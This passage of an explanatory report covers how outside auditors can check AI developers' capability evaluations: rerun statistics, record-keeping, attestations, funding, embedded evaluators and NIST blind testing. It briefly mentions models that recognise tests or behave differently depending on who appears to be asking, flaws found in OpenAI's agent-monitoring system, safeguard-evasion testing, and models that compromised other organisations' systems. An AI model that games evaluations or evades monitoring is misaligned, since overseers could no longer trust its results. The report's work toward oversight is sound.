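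Outside evaluators often work at this last level. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a capability. Their results can cast doubt on a developer's conclusion but are hard to compare with the developer's score. If a model can recognise tests, both the developer's results and the outside team's could be misleading. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need deeper access for this reason.

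### Why an honest rerun can fail

Suppose the rerun had produced 14 successes instead of 17. The score would be 7 points below the published one, but chance could easily explain the gap. One of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a standard deviation between runs of 1 point on 500 tasks. For an equally consistent agent on 60 tasks, this becomes

1 × √(500/60) ≈ 2.9 points.

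Two runs would then differ by up to about 8 points 95% of the time. If the agent had the same 30% chance of success on every task, that margin would be about 16 points. If the auditor and the developer each averaged five runs, the 8-point margin would fall to less than 4. They should agree beforehand on how large a gap counts as a failed rerun, so that neither can adjust the standard to suit the result.

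The model that was tested may also be unavailable. Developers retire old versions and sometimes test a pre-release version that customers never get. Even if the name is the same, the provider may now run the model differently.

A private scaffold causes a similar problem. If the developer won't share it, the auditor has to use another one, which makes the rerun a different test. Public scaffolds change too, and so do the software packages that an agent downloads while it works.

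Small differences in the prompt may also matter. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Transluce changed the user's apparent identity but kept the tasks the same. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an auditor should still use the developer's exact prompts in a rerun.

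An auditor can look for the cause of a failed rerun by changing one part of the configuration at a time. This is possible only if the developer kept the original parts:

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | The tested version in working order, with the test dates and the provider |
| Code | The exact versions of the scaffold, the grader and the evaluation software |
| Settings | Prompts, limits, reasoning effort, randomness and active safeguards |
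| Environment image | A saved copy of the test machines with all their software installed |
| Tasks | The version used, the answers and the grading rules |
| Logs | Every input, output, tool result and error, including those from discarded runs |

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats test suites, thresholds and grading rules as evidence of compliance for audits and incident investigations. Developers should therefore keep a dated record of each threshold, so that an auditor can tell whether the developer raised it after seeing the score.

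The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the records, a short string that software calculates from a file. Any edit to the file changes the string, so an auditor who receives the records later can check that nobody has changed them since the hash was published. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but it can't show that the records were complete or accurate to begin with.

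### Public summaries and private details

Developers can't publish everything an auditor needs, because some of it could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. But outsiders then have to rely on what the company tells them. After several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

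Layered disclosure is a compromise in which the public gets a summary with the score and the main test conditions, while a regulator or auditor gets the prompts, transcripts, code and sensitive tasks. An independent party links the summary to the private information by signing a statement, called an attestation, that it has seen and checked that information.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR nonpublic information about capabilities and monitoring, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which nonpublic details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

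The public part of a report can contain very little. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in the summer of 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing.

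METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of a risk report by Anthropic, is much closer to a useful attestation. METR lists the nonpublic evidence it considered, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to mark the conclusions that depend on this evidence, which readers can't check themselves.

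### What an attestation has to state

An auditor of the 60-task test might write, "We reviewed the developer's cyber evaluation and found its methods appropriate." This statement is almost worthless because readers can't tell whether the auditor checked the score or only talked to the staff.

A useful auditor's statement might read: "We recomputed the 30% score from all 60 outcomes and read all 60 transcripts. A faulty tool ended nine attempts, so the score does not show that the model is below the threshold. We did not see the scaffold's code or rerun the test. The developer chose us and paid us a fixed fee. It removed two passages about unpatched flaws; neither passage affects our findings."

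In its statement, the auditor tells readers which checks it made, what it found and what it couldn't examine. It also discloses its financial interest and the effect of the redactions. The auditor should add the date and the exact version of the report. If it checked the private records against a published hash, it should say so.

The attestation can also cover elicitation details that would be dangerous to publish, as Reed and colleagues suggest. For example, the auditor could confirm, without revealing which methods worked, that specialists spent 240 hours trying to get around the safeguards.

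OpenAI uses "attestation" differently in its agreement with Apollo Research, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", in which the developer vouches for its own information. This makes OpenAI answerable for the statement, but also gives it some control over what readers learn from its staff. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

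### Access isn't evidence

Deep access doesn't guarantee a useful evaluation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make the results useful now that major AI companies have promised access to their operations. In the invented example, six months in the developer's offices would provide no evidence for the 30% unless the auditor used that time to check the outcomes, the transcripts or the test.

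Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He argues that auditors mainly need access to people. An employee could tell the auditor in a minute that an earlier run had scored 44%, a result the auditor might never find in the files.

Evidence also has limited value if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It then looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded to those findings.

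| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

A specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, counted as a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not responding. The 86% is therefore the share of findings for which the public can't confirm that the company acted, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower.

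The study also found little public evidence that governments responded. It found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes, like those in food, drug and transport regulation.

When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI, the company told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. In a case like this, an auditor could follow up with a second, shorter attestation that lists each finding, the developer's response and whether the auditor tested that response.

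### When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can have the same problem, because it still needs access to the next model.

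Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a fund for independent assessments could work. AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time would have been about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

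This would break the direct financial tie, but a developer could still obstruct an assessor by delaying access. If contributions are voluntary, a developer could also threaten to stop contributing after a damaging report. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would require legislation.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period. A new assessor is less likely to depend on the company, but it has to learn the system from scratch and might miss faults that its predecessor would have recognised. Using several evaluators at once would keep more of that knowledge and make it harder for the company to shop for a favourable opinion. But it costs more, and qualified people are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

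AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out further protections. Evaluators should have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Their payment should not depend on their findings, and they should have no other significant business with the company. Many signatories work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from demand for evaluators, but most of these conditions would also restrict what evaluators can accept.

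Mandatory audits would make it harder for a developer to drop a critical auditor altogether. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. A legal standard for audits should therefore specify which records an auditor must receive and which checks the auditor must make, since a general duty to "obtain an audit" could be met with a one-sentence attestation.

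### Have developers kept their promise to embed evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams' access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

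There is a good case for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model can't catch risks that arise earlier, during development or internal use. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in this conclusion. But an embedded evaluator could also see discarded runs and abandoned scaffolds, which would help show whether the developer had picked a convenient score to publish.

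Working inside a company could also make evaluators less critical. Chiodo worries that they will befriend the staff they are supposed to criticise, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

METR had started work at Anthropic by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's terms at Anthropic, which Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

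| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
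| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two public reports, with restrictions on information from staff |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Can cover evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain the effect |

On these terms, Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR, judging mainly by the company's own description. Its other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs approval to publish. That restriction matters because the review is close to the kind of audit that readers of dangerous capability results need. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

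OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

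OpenAI's first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards rather than on its published capability scores. Transluce's work comes closest to an audit of OpenAI's evaluations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out what they miss. The interpretability company Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

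The six companies that signed the White House accord later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announced milestones don't specify which records the auditor will see or what it will publish.

### NIST's tests on blind data

An outside body can also test the model on data the developer has never seen, instead of relying on the developer's score. NIST started a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute datasets and tasks and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models and see how they compare with others on the same metrics.

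AITE covers only a small range of tests so far. It starts with large vision language models, which process images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST plans four phases and the first accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST warns against using the early results to predict performance across all real-world applications.

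Blind data makes it much less likely that a model has seen the answers in training, and common scoring rules out some differences between evaluators. But AITE is voluntary, and its first subjects don't include hacking or weapons. Blind data also doesn't ensure good elicitation, so a low score could still understate what a model can do.

Secrecy is harder to maintain when the evaluator wants to hide its questions and the developer wants to hide its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. If this works for agentic tests, an auditor could run private cyber tasks on an unreleased model without either side revealing its secrets. The auditor would still need the transcripts to find out why an attempt failed.
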